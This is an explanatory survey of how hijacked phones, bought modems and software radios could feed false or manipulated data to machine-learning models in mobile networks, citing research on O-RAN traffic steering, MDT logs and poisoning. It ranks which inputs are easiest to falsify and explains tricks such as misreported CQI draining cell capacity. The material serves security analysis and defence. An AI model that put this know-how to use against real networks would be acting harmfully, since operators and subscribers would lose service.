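# Compromised user devices and bots as sources of false data for machine learning in mobile networks

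## What mobile networks learn from the devices they serve

A mobile network consists of radio sites, called base stations, and a central system, called the core, that connects them to each other and to the internet. Each base station covers one or more areas called cells. The phones, modems, sensors and vehicles that connect as subscribers are called user equipment (UE) in the standards, or simply devices. Devices move, buildings obstruct signals and crowds gather, so the network has to keep deciding which cell should serve each device and how strongly each cell should transmit, and predicting where capacity will run short.

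Machine-learning models can take over some of these decisions, but they need data that the network cannot easily gather alone. For example, a base station cannot measure how much of its transmitted power reaches a phone in a basement, so it requests the figure from the phone. This works as long as phones report correctly, but an attacker who controls enough of them can skew the models' decisions with false reports, without breaking into the network.

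### From a phone to a decision

Every cell broadcasts reference signals, which are patterns already stored on the phone. As a train leaves a city, a passenger's phone measures these signals from the cell that serves it and from nearby cells, then sends the values to its base station in a measurement report. The base station forwards the values, along with its own traffic counts, to a data store. Engineers call this stream of measurements and events telemetry. A model uses the latest telemetry to predict, for example, that a cell further down the line would give the phone a faster connection. The network then orders a handover, which moves the phone's connection to that cell.

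Four numbers carry most of the radio information. *Physical layer measurements* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines the first three for 5G. The fourth is a short summary that the device computes for the base station. The values for good and poor links are engineers' rules of thumb and vary with the network.

| Measurement | What it describes | Good link | Poor link |
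|---|---|---|---|
| Reference signal received power (RSRP) | Average power of a cell's reference signal at the device | −80 dBm or higher | −110 dBm or lower |
| Reference signal received quality (RSRQ) | RSRP relative to everything the device receives on the channel | About −10 dB | About −20 dB |
| Signal to interference and noise ratio (SINR) | Reference signal power divided by interference plus noise | 20 dB or higher | 0 dB or lower |
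| Channel quality indicator (CQI) | An index from 0 to 15 for the fastest transmission format the device could decode reliably | 12 to 15 | 1 to 3 |

The unit dBm expresses power relative to one milliwatt, and every step of 10 means a factor of ten. An RSRP of −95 dBm is therefore about 0.3 trillionths of a watt. RSRQ follows from RSRP by a formula:

RSRQ = N × RSRP / RSSI

Here RSSI, the received signal strength indicator, is the total power the device receives from all sources across N blocks of spectrum. Suppose the passenger's phone measures an RSRP of −95 dBm and an RSSI of −66 dBm over 50 blocks. Its RSRQ is then −12 dB. If a neighbouring cell becomes busy and the RSSI rises to −62 dBm, RSRQ falls to −16 dB, although the serving cell's signal has not changed. This difference would not be detectable by a model with only RSRP as input.

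ETSI's definitions let device makers decide how many samples of the reference signal a device averages, provided the result meets the accuracy requirements. Two uncompromised phones side by side can therefore report slightly different values, and a network has to tolerate the difference.

### Measurements that carry a location

Mobile networks use ordinary measurement reports for immediate handover decisions. To find holes in its coverage, an operator also needs to know where each measurement was taken. Operators traditionally sent out engineers in vehicles with test receivers, but Ijaz, Raza and colleagues (2023) point out in *An AI-Enabled Framework to Defend Ingenious MDT-based Attacks* that these drive tests cover only paved roads. The Minimization of Drive Tests (MDT) standard lets subscribers' devices do much of this work. It comes from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that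 writes the specifications for mobile networks.

3GPP's *Radio measurement collection for Minimization of Drive Tests (MDT)* (2021) describes two modes. In immediate mode, a device with an active connection sends its measurements as soon as a reporting condition applies, and the base station adds the time. In logged mode, a device without an active connection stores measurements in its own memory at set intervals or, in 5G, when a particular event occurs, such as the loss of coverage. When it next connects, it sets a single bit to indicate that it holds a log, and the network may then request the log. A device should keep an uncollected log for 48 hours after the logging period ends, though switching the device off erases it. Logged mode can therefore document places with no signal, where a device cannot send immediate reports.

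Each entry in a log includes a time stamp and the identity of the serving cell. It can also list up to six neighbouring cells on the same frequency and up to three on each of the other frequencies. If the device has a satellite position, it adds latitude and longitude, and a 5G device may add its speed, its orientation and the air pressure. Without a satellite position, the operator can still estimate where the device was from which cells it received and how strongly, a pattern that 3GPP calls an RF fingerprint.

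### Where the models sit

Self-organizing network (SON) functions came first, in the 4G era. They adjust cell settings automatically, and many act on MDT reports. Ijaz and colleagues list load balancing between cells, energy saving and cell outage compensation among them. When reports of very weak signal from one area suggest that a cell has failed, outage compensation raises the transmit power of neighbouring cells to fill the gap. Telling a failed cell from ordinary bad reception is the difficult step, and researchers have trained several kinds of model to do it, including autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to reproduce normal data, so poor reproduction indicates an anomaly.

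The RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC) is part of O-RAN, a newer architecture for the radio access network (RAN), which includes the base stations. O-RAN splits the base station into components with open interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment and software from different vendors. The RIC comes in two versions, which Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish by speed in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*. The near-real-time RIC hosts applications called xApps, which react within 10 milliseconds to one second. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, which take longer than a second and handle matters such as policy and training models for the xApps.

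Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) write in *Rogue Cell* that one near-real-time RIC can affect the quality of service of hundreds or even thousands of connections. The RIC can also act on a single subscriber. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) describes the standard control message an xApp uses to tell a base station to hand a specific device over to a chosen cell.

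The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) sits further from the radio, in the 5G core, where other core functions subscribe to its statistics and predictions. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies one of its uses, predicting where devices will go next. These predictions are based on records of which base station each device connects to and when, which usually come from the core function that manages mobility. If the model predicts that a commuter will reach the business district at half past eight, the network can prepare connections and nearby computing capacity before the commuter arrives. Because the timing matters as much as the place, the paper counts a prediction as correct only if both the location and the time slot are right.

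### Traffic steering, step by step

Traffic steering is the choice of a serving cell for each device. The simplest method picks the cell with the highest RSRP. That method ignores crowding, and a weaker cell with few users may well give a better connection than a strong cell with many. The O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project that builds software for the architecture, offers an alternative that forecasts the service a device would receive in each cell. Four xApps share the work, and both Aizikovich and colleagues and Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, describe the sequence:

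1. The monitoring xApp collects measurements about devices and cells from the base stations and writes them to a shared database.
2. The anomaly detection xApp runs every 10 milliseconds and lists the devices whose quality of experience looks abnormal.
3. The steering xApp receives the list and requests a forecast for each device on it.
4. The quality prediction xApp forecasts how well each candidate cell would serve the device.
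5. The steering xApp compares the forecasts under a policy that the operator has set, and either leaves the device where it is or orders a handover.

The models inside these xApps are fairly simple. Aizikovich and colleagues used an isolation forest for anomaly detection. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a device as anomalous if only a few splits separate it from the rest. For the forecasts, they used vector autoregression, which predicts the next values of several quantities from the past values of all of them.

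The O-RAN Software Community's *User’s Guide* gives an example in which the device belongs to a train passenger. The anomaly detector flags the device because its RSRP and SINR have degraded. The prediction xApp returns downlink speeds of 2 million for the serving cell and of 1 million and 5 million for two neighbours (the guide gives no units). Under the policy's threshold of 5, the steering xApp moves any device whose downlink speed is 5% below that of a neighbouring cell. The second neighbour's speed exceeds the serving cell's by far more than this, so the steering xApp issues the handover command. A fifth, optional xApp can relay the command to the base station.

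A 5% margin is narrow, so when the forecasts for two cells are close, a modest error in one is enough to send a subscriber to the wrong cell. Each handover also uses some of the network's resources.

*Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks* (2022) instead presents a single steering xApp that makes handover decisions directly, using network metrics for each device and the radio measurements that phones report.

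### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means manipulating the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Habler and colleagues give the example of a quality model that classifies an excellent signal as poor. In the steering sequence, that mistake puts a well-served device on the list of anomalies, and the network makes unnecessary forecasts and perhaps an unnecessary handover. The model does not change, so the errors stop when the misleading input stops.

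Poisoning means manipulating the data a model trains or retrains on so that its later outputs are wrong. Habler and colleagues give the example of a quality model that ends up assigning all devices to one cell. Honest subscribers would then crowd into that cell, even after the attacker's devices had left, until the operator retrained the model on clean data.

Models that learn from live data are open to both attacks because each record is used first as an input and later as a training example. Operators need to retrain their models as cells, buildings and habits change. Habler and colleagues observe that the steering software does not check its device and cell metrics for this kind of manipulation. They add that the data repository keeps the wrong classifications along with the manipulated signals, so one model's mistakes can become training data for the next. They argue this from the design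 of the software; the attack they implemented was evasion.

A model's exposure to false data depends on when it is trained. The isolation forest of Aizikovich and colleagues is trained before deployment, so false data could fool it but could not change it until someone retrained it. Their forecasting xApp, by contrast, trains a model for each neighbouring cell as part of its operation. If that training draws on recent telemetry, a false value can quickly distort both the model and the forecast, which makes evasion and poisoning hard to distinguish.

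An operator could retrain less often, which would slow down poisoning but leave the model out of date. It may also be hard to keep retraining less often when predictions get worse. Al Atiiq and colleagues note that the operator may conclude that people have started to move differently and retrain on newer data, including the data that made the predictions worse.

### How far operators use such models

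Research from 2025 and 2026 shows more clearly what the industry is building than how many operators let machine learning models make decisions that affect live subscribers.

Standards work on collecting device data for AI is growing. In November 2025, Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon drafted *Correction on AI for Air Interface Feature in TS 37320* (2025), a change to 3GPP's MDT specification. It describes a form of immediate MDT in which devices also log radio measurements to support "network-side data collection", and it belongs to a work item on AI for the radio link. The draft is a proposal for discussion and does not show that any network collects data this way, but it suggests that the reporting channel built for coverage maps will also supply AI models.

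The open-source software has also matured. The release that Habler and colleagues examined in 2022 had no working quality prediction xApp and ran only on a fixed dataset. By 2025 Aizikovich and colleagues could run the whole loop, with simulated devices that moved, reported measurements and received handover orders from the community's RIC software. In 2026 Mayhoub and colleagues described machine-learning models as widely adopted in O-RAN applications such as traffic steering, anomaly detection and energy optimization, and saw work moving on to agents built on large language models. They were describing research directions, so their account doesn't show how many commercial networks use these models.

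The experiments do not fill the gap, because they relied on simulation. Aizikovich and colleagues simulated the radio network, as did *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks*. Al Atiiq and colleagues knew of no movement data from operators that they could use, so they generated their own with an Ericsson simulator, laid over the real cell sites of the Indian operator Airtel. The presence of SON functions does not show that a network uses a learned model either, because such functions can act on MDT reports with fixed rules. Applying the experimental results to a commercial network therefore requires assuming that the operator runs a similar model on similar inputs and lets it change settings without a person checking first.

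## What an attacker who controls devices can and cannot do

Experiments on false device data often assume that whoever holds a phone fully controls it, including the signal strength it reports. Such control is hard to get on an ordinary phone, because a separate chip measures the signal and writes the report, and few owners or malware writers can change how that chip works. The false data an attacker can produce therefore depends on how they got the devices and how much of each device they control.

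### Hijacked, bought and impersonated devices

*Survey on 5G Physical Layer Security Threats and Countermeasures* (Harvanek, Bolcek and colleagues, 2024) describes malware in downloaded apps as a common way to compromise devices, and also lists phishing messages, harmful QR codes and unknown wireless connections. Trojan horses can then join many phones into a botnet that the attacker controls remotely. The phones belong to real subscribers with ordinary histories, so their activity attracts little attention. But the attacker can't choose where the owners take them, and most will be far from any particular cell the attacker wants to affect.

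Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Networks* that in most cases a device needs only a valid subscription to join a 5G network. An attacker can lawfully buy phones or modems, choose where to put them, including all in one cell, and work on their software for as long as necessary.

Impersonation means appearing as a subscriber without having that subscriber's device. Cloning a SIM requires extracting the secret key it shares with the operator, which card makers design their cards to prevent. The temporary identifiers that devices send before encryption starts are easier targets. *Quantum-Augmented AI/ML for O-RAN* (2025) assumes an attacker who uses commercial software radios and open-source cellular software to replay or spoof these identifiers and inject forged messages before the network has set up its security. This can disrupt connections and distort counts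 of connection attempts. The attacker cannot send measurement reports in another subscriber's name, because a 5G device sends those only after security is active, and the attacker lacks the keys.

### How deep the control reaches

A smartphone has two main processors. The application processor runs Android or iOS and all the apps. The baseband processor runs separate software that handles calls, texts and mobile data. *BaseMirror* (Li, Wen and Lin, 2024) describes the baseband as a self-contained system with closed software and largely undocumented functions. On Android, the operating system communicates with the baseband through a set of commands called the Radio Interface Layer. iPhones have a similar separation, according to *ARIstoteles* (2026).

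The baseband measures the reference signals, calculates RSRP and CQI, and composes the measurement reports. Apps and the operating system communicate with it through a command interface, so an attacker who controls them has much less influence over radio data than one might expect.

| Depth of control | What the attacker can change | Can the attacker falsify radio measurements? |
|---|---|---|
| App | When the device sends traffic, how much and to where | No |
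| Operating system | The same, plus when the radio connects and what other apps receive as the device's location | Not directly; the attacker can only send commands to the baseband |
| Radio firmware | Any value that the device itself writes | Yes |
| Software radio | Every message, since the attacker supplies the whole device in software | Yes |

Ordinary phone malware works at the app level. It can start downloads at chosen moments, and the resulting traffic will enter the input data of a model that forecasts demand. It cannot make the phone report a signal strength of −80 dBm where the chip measures −110 dBm.

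Malware with high privileges can do more, because it can send commands to the baseband. Li and colleagues analysed the command libraries from 28 Samsung firmware images and recovered 873 commands that Samsung had not made public. On a Galaxy A53, they turned eight of them into working attacks. Most cut off the phone's mobile service, and three of those left the baseband needing new firmware. One attack gave access to the phone's file system. None changed a reported signal strength. Some chip may have an undocumented command that does so, but these results give no evidence of one.

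Attackers can also target the baseband directly. Li and colleagues cite researchers who ran their own code on basebands over the air, including on recent 5G devices. An attacker who did this could in principle rewrite measurement reports. However, each attack depends on a flaw in particular chips and firmware versions, so building a large and varied botnet this way would probably be much harder than spreading a malicious app.

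Someone who owns a device can gain access to its radio firmware. In *Operator, can you hear me?*, Vlad, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran altered radio firmware on a 5G modem module of a kind that manufacturers build into routers and industrial equipment. They had full access to the module and connected it to a test network. They could read and change the firmware's memory as it ran, and they monitored the part that exchanges radio control messages, the type of message that carries measurement reports. They were looking for security flaws in the firmware, so their work shows only that the part of the device that handles these messages is accessible, and gaining that access took considerable reverse engineering. Apruzzese and colleagues note that if all the devices are of the same brand, an attacker has to learn how to defeat their protections only once.

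A software radio avoids the firmware problem. It is general-purpose radio hardware running a program that acts as the phone, so whoever writes the program decides what goes into each field of the messages it sends. It still needs a valid SIM to authenticate, and the network then treats it like any other subscriber.

Hijacked phones are therefore best suited to attacking models of traffic and demand, while false signal reports generally require modems or software radios that the attacker owns. Location is an intermediate case, because malware can feed a false position to other apps, but that position may not appear in an MDT log since many phones have their satellite receiver on the same chip as the modem.

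### The myopic attacker

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually classify attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that even the black-box attacker is unrealistic for a mobile network, because a model's outputs may be visible only from inside the network, and anyone able to read them would already have broken into critical infrastructure.

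They propose a weaker attacker, whom they call myopic because this attacker's view ends at the device. Let F be the set of features that the model reads, K the features that the attacker knows about, and C the features that the attacker can deliberately change. Then

C ⊆ K ⊆ F

In one case study, a model reads summaries of network connections to decide which devices need a high-priority share of the network. The attacker guesses that the summaries include addresses, ports, durations, packet counts and byte counts. The network assigns the addresses and its own equipment records the durations, so the attacker can deliberately change only the packet and byte counts. Extra packets may also alter the recorded duration, so a change can affect features that the attacker cannot set directly, and even features that the attacker does not know exist.

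The attacker succeeds by finding a change ε for which

M(F(x + ε)) ≠ M(F(x))

Here x is the raw data from the device's normal behaviour, F(x) is the list of feature values that the network computes from it, and M is the model. The correct answer is the same in both cases, so a different output is an error. Many laboratory attacks add ε to the finished features, as in M(F(x) + ε), and can then adjust each number separately. But an attacker who controls a device can only change its behaviour or its reports, which the network then turns into features.

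The myopic attacker never sees the model's output, M(F(x + ε)). The model passes it to a network function, which combines it with other information, such as the actions of other devices, before allocating any resources. The attacker's phone may get a slower connection afterwards, but other phones may too, and the cause could be unrelated to the attack, such as a crowd at a football match. Without usable feedback, the attacker has to guess which change will work.

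Apruzzese and colleagues think guessing is good enough for an attacker who only wants to cost the operator money. Operators promise certain levels of service and pay penalties when they miss them, so even poor service to the attacker's own devices could support a complaint. Several telecom companies acknowledged this risk in interviews with the researchers.

The myopic attacker knows little but has full control of the device, from the apps to the hardware. The researchers defend full control as a standard assumption in security analysis. The assumption is mild when the attacker only sends extra traffic, which any phone can do, but much stronger when the attacker reports false RSRP or CQI, because that requires taking control of the radio firmware or building a software radio.

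### An attacker who sees the decisions

Habler and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker. They sort the capabilities of everyone who might attack an O-RAN model into access and knowledge, and assign a set to each type of attacker. A device gets four:

- Sensor data access: it can manipulate the data that it sends.
- Decision access: it experiences the model's final decisions, though not the confidence scores behind them.
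- Task knowledge: its controller knows what the model is for and what kinds of inputs and outputs it has.
- Raw data knowledge: its controller knows what data the model trains on, but not how the network processes that data into features.

Decision access is the main difference from the myopic model, because an attacker who sees results can learn from failed attempts. Some attacks require more than this. In the scheme of Habler and colleagues, estimating a model's weak points by repeated queries requires confidence scores, which a device never receives. Decision access is enough for a transfer attack if the attacker has a suitable dataset. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, finds inputs that fool it and tries them on the real model.

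Whether a device can see the network's decisions depends on the function. In traffic steering, the device receives handover commands. An attacker with two phones on the same table could have them report different values and watch which one the network moves. This evidence is noisy because cell load and the operator's policy also affect the outcome, but it is more than the myopic attacker gets. A prediction of where subscribers will be tomorrow stays inside the core, so the myopic model describes that case better.

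Habler and colleagues classify poisoning attacks as requiring write access to the training dataset, which they do not assign to devices. Apruzzese and colleagues let the myopic attacker poison a model by behaving oddly while the network collects data for the next round of training. The second view seems right where an operator retrains on live reports, since every device then contributes to the training set. A device still cannot edit other subscribers' records or attach labels of its choosing.

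### Why an authenticated report can be false

When a device connects, its SIM and the operator's core prove to each other that they hold the same secret key. The device and the base station use keys derived from it to encrypt messages and detect tampering. A measurement report that passes these checks came from a device with that SIM, and nobody altered it on the way.

The device encrypts and integrity-protects a report only after the baseband has written it. If altered firmware writes −80 dBm where the chip measured −110 dBm, the device protects the false value as it would the true one. The network then receives a report that passes the integrity check but overstates the signal power by a factor of a thousand. CQI lacks even this protection, because devices send it in low-level control signals, below the layer at which 5G encrypts messages and checks their integrity.

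Security engineers have long made this distinction. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data without authorisation or by accident. The term concerns whether values stay constant, and the glossary uses a separate term, correctness integrity, for the information that the values represent. It defines data origin authentication as confirming only that the source is the one claimed.

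Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, found the same gap in the O-RAN security specifications. They include controls for the authenticity, authorisation, confidentiality and integrity of components and data, but Al-Eryani found none that tests whether a control action suits the network's actual state.

Device attestation would check a device's software as well as its SIM. A protected part of the device records which software started, signs the record with a key that the software cannot read, and sends it to a verifier. The verifier compares the record with a list of approved versions. If the record covered the radio firmware, altered firmware would fail the comparison, and a software radio would have no approved key to sign with.

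Attesting only the operating system would not help much, because the baseband runs separate software. The check also has to be anchored in hardware. The module that Vlad and colleagues studied verified its radio firmware, but the verification ran in software they already controlled, so they bypassed it. Even a sound scheme usually describes the software that started, so it can miss an attacker who exploits a flaw afterwards. Operators would also have to decide what to do with older phones and cheap sensors that cannot attest.

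Attestation also cannot detect a false input from outside the device. Suppose an attacker with no control over a phone transmits imitation satellite signals near it. The phone calculates a position two kilometres from its true location and records it in its MDT log, next to a correct RSRP. Its SIM and firmware are genuine and its owner has done nothing wrong, but the operator's coverage map now has a real measurement in the wrong place.

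| Situation | SIM authentication and integrity checks | Attestation of the radio firmware | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware reports a false RSRP | Pass | Fails | False |
| Imitation satellite signals deceive an honest phone | Pass | Passes | False |
| An attacker's unmodified phones crowd into one cell | Pass | Passes | True |

### The truthful adversary

The last row of the table describes what Al-Eryani calls a truthful adversary, an attacker whose devices correctly report conditions that the attacker deliberately caused. If fifty phones download large files in one cell, the cell becomes busy and its users' connections get worse. Every report of this is accurate, so no cryptographic check can detect the attack.

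Al-Eryani distinguishes this attacker from two stronger ones. A channel adversary can write any value into a limited number of the network's measurement channels, and an infrastructure adversary controls a base station. The paper's theorems cover only the channel adversary and apply to a safety monitor that takes control from a learned model when cells approach overload. Al-Eryani argues that such a monitor can cope with the truthful adversary because the overload is real and the monitor detects it.

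That argument holds if the attacker changes the thing the monitor is meant to measure. A demonstration on Google Maps in Berlin that became widely known in February 2020 shows what can happen when a system infers one thing from measurements of another. The artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 smartphones slowly along the street, and Google Maps treated the phones as cars in slow traffic and displayed a jam. CNN reported that the roads look empty in Weckert's footage and that he described drivers being rerouted around the supposed jam.

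Nobody had tampered with the phones. In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert explained that each had its own SIM card and Google account and was running navigation. Buying that many phones was too expensive, so he borrowed some from friends and rented the rest. Gathering them for a single day took more than a year of planning. The phones' apparent positions and slow speeds were accurate, but it was wrong to infer from them that cars were moving slowly.

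The attacker in Al-Eryani's example creates real congestion, whereas Weckert used accurate data to create only the appearance of it. A monitor that estimated road traffic from the same phones would have been as wrong as the map. Mobile networks are open to the same problem wherever a model uses device reports as a proxy for something else. Al-Eryani notes that measures of cell load derived from handset reports are such proxies, which an attacker with devices in the cell can influence without falsifying any field.

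The demonstration also had limits. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, the effect did not appear when the cart stood still, and Weckert's group often had to pull it up and down the same street before a jam showed. When another vehicle using Maps drove past, the street returned to normal on the map. Data from one vehicle moving at normal speed apparently outweighed data from the phones in the cart, so the trick depended on a nearly empty road.

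The evidence consists of Weckert's video and interviews, without a controlled test. 9to5Google initially warned that the video might be fake, but this is unlikely because Google did not dispute the result when it replied. Google also confirmed that it normally treats many devices running Maps in one place as a sign of a traffic jam. Android Authority reports that others repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones. This evidence supports the general mechanism, but it concerns a map service that collects locations through an app and does not show how a mobile operator's models would react.

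### Devices compared with malicious applications and rogue cells

Researchers disagree about whether a real attacker would choose to attack through devices. Al-Eryani calls handsets the adversary's "cheapest asset", and Apruzzese and colleagues write that an attacker can legitimately add many devices at low cost without compromising any part of the network.

Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, consider a malicious application, or xApp, on the RAN Intelligent Controller. They write that deploying one takes "minimal financial investment". They assume that weak vetting or a platform flaw lets the xApp in, much as harmful apps sometimes get into phone app stores, and that it can then read and write the controller's shared database. In their test, they replaced letters in 5 of 1,016 stored messages with lookalikes from other alphabets. All ten versions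 of a conventional anomaly detector crashed at the first altered message. An attacker who controls only phones could not have done this, because a device cannot edit the database where the network stores its messages.

The two sides contradict each other less than their wording suggests, because neither offers a measured comparison between a malicious xApp and a set of phones. Dayaratne and colleagues compare the xApp with jamming and with enrolling fake network nodes. They mention fake devices as another threat but do not compare their cost with that of the xApp. Al-Eryani gives no prices for handsets.

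An attacker may need few resources to write an xApp, but getting it installed is a larger obstacle. Either an operator has to install it, or the attacker has to compromise a supplier whose software the operator already trusts. Habler and colleagues consider a supplier compromise plausible and point to earlier supply-chain attacks in other industries. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) examines how O-RAN authenticates new applications and controls their access to the database, and argues that an attacker could exploit the limits of both. In 2026, Mayhoub and colleagues still listed malicious xApps and rApps among the threats to O-RAN data.

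An attacker who gets past these controls has much greater reach. Habler and colleagues assign an xApp's developer access to raw data, features, training data or the model's confidence scores, depending on which component the xApp serves. A single malicious xApp could therefore misrepresent thousands of subscribers, while a phone can misreport only its own observations.

An attacker could also use a rogue cell instead of devices. Aizikovich and colleagues studied a cell that falsifies its own performance indicators to mislead the traffic steering xApp. Such a cell can send false data about its own condition to every model that takes the cell into account, which a device cannot do. But the attacker must control base station equipment that the operator has accepted into the network.

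For an outsider, devices look like the easier starting point, particularly if the attack needs only real traffic or movement. The advantage is smaller if the attack needs false radio measurements, because the attacker then has to work with firmware or software radios. The comparison also depends on whether the operator uses third-party xApps. A network without them has none for an attacker to exploit, but it still has to accept devices from the public.

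## Which inputs are most exposed to manipulation

A model may use both the signal strength that a phone reports and the number of spectrum blocks that the base station has assigned to that phone. Someone who controls the phone can falsify only the signal strength, because the base station counts the blocks itself. The harm from a false report depends on how much signal strength affects the model's output.

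Four questions define how exposed an input is:

1. Who writes the value?
2. Can the network check it against anything that the device does not control?
3. How much does the model's output depend on it?
4. How many other users does that output affect?

An attacker can more easily get a wrong value into the model if the attacker controls the device that reports it and nothing checks the report. The attacker gains more from doing so if the model relies heavily on that input and the effects spread widely. An input is highly exposed only if it is both easy to falsify and worth falsifying. For example, a phone's owner chooses when it connects, but that is harmless if the model doesn't use the time.

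Checking a phone's reports requires evidence from outside the device, such as the base station's own measurement of the phone's signal or reports from other phones nearby. A network could also compare the phone's RSRP with its CQI, since the two usually rise and fall together. Mayhoub and colleagues describe an analysis of O-RAN data in which RSRP, RSRQ, SINR, CQI and the transmission format formed one tightly coupled group. However, the device reports the first four of these, and the base station chooses the format largely from the CQI. An attacker who keeps the reported values consistent would therefore pass the comparison, which would catch only one who changes some values but not the others.

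### Device-authored and network-measured inputs

Al-Eryani divides a network's measurements into values derived from handset reports and values that the base station computes from its own state. The second group includes the base station's use of resource blocks (the units of spectrum it assigns to devices) and its admission counters, which record the connections it accepts. A device can raise values in the second group by sending real traffic, but it cannot forge them.

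Individual inputs can also be divided into device-authored inputs, which the device itself writes, and network-measured inputs, which the network computes and a device can influence only through its behaviour. Al-Eryani points out that this split is fixed and known in advance, so an operator can sort a model's inputs before deploying it.

| Input | Who writes it | Independent check | Models that depend on it | Who else a wrong output affects |
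|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Device-authored | Serving cell and signal timing, both coarse | Coverage mapping, power allocation | Users across the cell or mapped area |
| RSRP and RSRQ | Device-authored | Reports from nearby devices | Traffic steering, outage detection | Few users in steering, a whole area in outage detection |
| CQI | Device-authored | The base station's measurements of the device's signal, in part | Choice of transmission format | Users who share the cell's capacity |
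| Neighbour-cell lists | Device-authored | The operator's map of its cells | Traffic steering, position estimates | Users of the listed cells |
| MDT logs | Device-authored | Very little in logged mode | Coverage mapping, outage detection | Everyone in the mapped area |
| Handover history | Network-measured, though device reports trigger many handovers | Records in both cells and the core | Mobility prediction | Users whose resources follow the prediction |
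| Traffic volume | Network-measured | Counts at several points in the network | Demand forecasting | Everyone in the cell |
| Timing measurements | Either, depending on the method | Arrival times at other base stations | Positioning, detection of signalling attacks | Usually few users |
| Resource-block use | Network-measured | The base station's scheduling records | Load balancing, energy saving | Users of the cell and its neighbours |
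| Admission counters | Network-measured | Registration records in the core | Load balancing, congestion control | Users of the cell and its neighbours |

The entries in the authorship column follow from how mobile networks work. Those in the other columns are rough judgements, and an operator would have to reassess them for each model.

MDT logs and satellite positions are the most exposed. The network can do little to verify where a phone was when it logged a measurement, yet the entry goes into a map that the operator may use to set transmit power for a whole neighbourhood. A false CQI is just as easy to send once the attacker controls the radio firmware, but it mostly harms the attacker's own connection.

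Positions can also reach a model without MDT, through O-RAN's enrichment information. This is context that the radio network does not have, which the non-real-time controller passes to the near-real-time controller. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, the location and velocity of devices is the only type that the O-RAN specifications themselves currently define. If the location comes from the phone's satellite receiver, the xApp receives, through a trusted interface, a value that the device supplied.

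### Borderline cases

The component that supplies a metric to the controller may not have generated it. For example, a buffer status report tells the base station how much data a device is waiting to send, and the base station assigns resource blocks accordingly. Mayhoub and colleagues list both this report and resource-block use among the metrics of the O-DU, the part of an O-RAN base station that schedules transmissions. The O-DU supplies both metrics to the controller, but the device generates the buffer report. A device with altered firmware could therefore report a full buffer and receive resource blocks it doesn't need.

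Summaries make it even harder to tell which data came from user devices. Base stations combine their measurements into key performance measurements for each device, cell or slice, and send these to the controller at regular intervals. A cell's summary can include its resource-block use, its number of connected devices and figures based on CQI. The CQI figures depend on values reported by devices, but an xApp receives every field from the same base station in the same format. To show which fields depend on device reports, the operator would have to label each one with its original source.

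Handover history can also be manipulated, even though the network writes every record itself. Many handovers happen because a phone reported that another cell was stronger. If that report was false, the network makes an unnecessary handover and records it accurately. A model that learns from handovers cannot distinguish that record from the others.

A false report can also change how many resource blocks a cell uses. In 3GPP's basic CQI table, index 12 corresponds to about 3.9 bits per radio symbol and index 3 to about 0.38. If a phone's link supports index 12 but the phone reports index 3, a base station that follows the report needs about ten times as many blocks to deliver the same file. The block counter is still right, because the base station did use those blocks. An attacker whose phone can falsify its CQI can therefore use up a cell's blocks with far less traffic than the counter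 suggests.

Timing is harder to classify. A base station measures when a device's signal arrives and tells the device how much earlier to transmit. This correction, called timing advance, grows with distance, so it also shows roughly how far away the device is. The base station sets this value, but a device with altered firmware can distort it by transmitting late, without sending a false value. A delay of one microsecond makes the device appear 150 metres further away, because radio waves travel 300 metres in that time and the correction covers the round trip. In some other positioning methods, the device measures arrival times itself and reports them, which makes the value device-authored.

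Timing advance is used for security as well as for locating phones. Mayhoub and colleagues describe an xApp that uses timing advance and long-term statistics on connection requests to detect signalling storms, in which devices flood the network with them. An attacker who can shift the timing of many devices might be able to make a storm harder to detect, though this has not been shown.

### False signal strength against extra traffic

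Apruzzese and colleagues tested how much one model depended on different inputs. The model predicts the channel quality indicator (CQI) at the base station. Devices cannot report CQI constantly, because each report uses radio capacity, and a report may be out of date by the time it arrives. The model therefore estimates the current CQI from measurements that devices send more often, up to once per millisecond. It uses these measurements unchecked, because checking them would cause the delay that the model is meant to avoid.

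The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict CQI. The training data came from ElasticMon, a synthetic 5G dataset with about 27,000 samples. The model's 16 inputs included RSRP, RSRQ, the device's remaining transmit power, the blocks and data volumes assigned in each direction, and several packet statistics. Its predictions, rounded to the nearest whole number, matched the true CQI 95% of the time.

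They then attacked the trained forest in four ways. One attack replaced each RSRP with a random value from elsewhere in the dataset and adjusted RSRQ to match. The other three increased the packet count, the byte count or both, in seven steps from 0.1 to 10 standard deviations.

| What the attacker changed | Effect on the undefended forest |
|---|---|
| RSRP | Large loss of accuracy |
| Packets only | None |
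| Bytes only | None |
| Packets and bytes together | Some loss, greater for small increases than for large ones |

The researchers found the last result almost counterintuitive, but the way decision trees work may explain part of it. A tree compares each feature with fixed thresholds, so once a packet count is above the highest threshold, adding more packets doesn't change the tree's output. Smaller increases can leave the count between thresholds, where it still affects the output.

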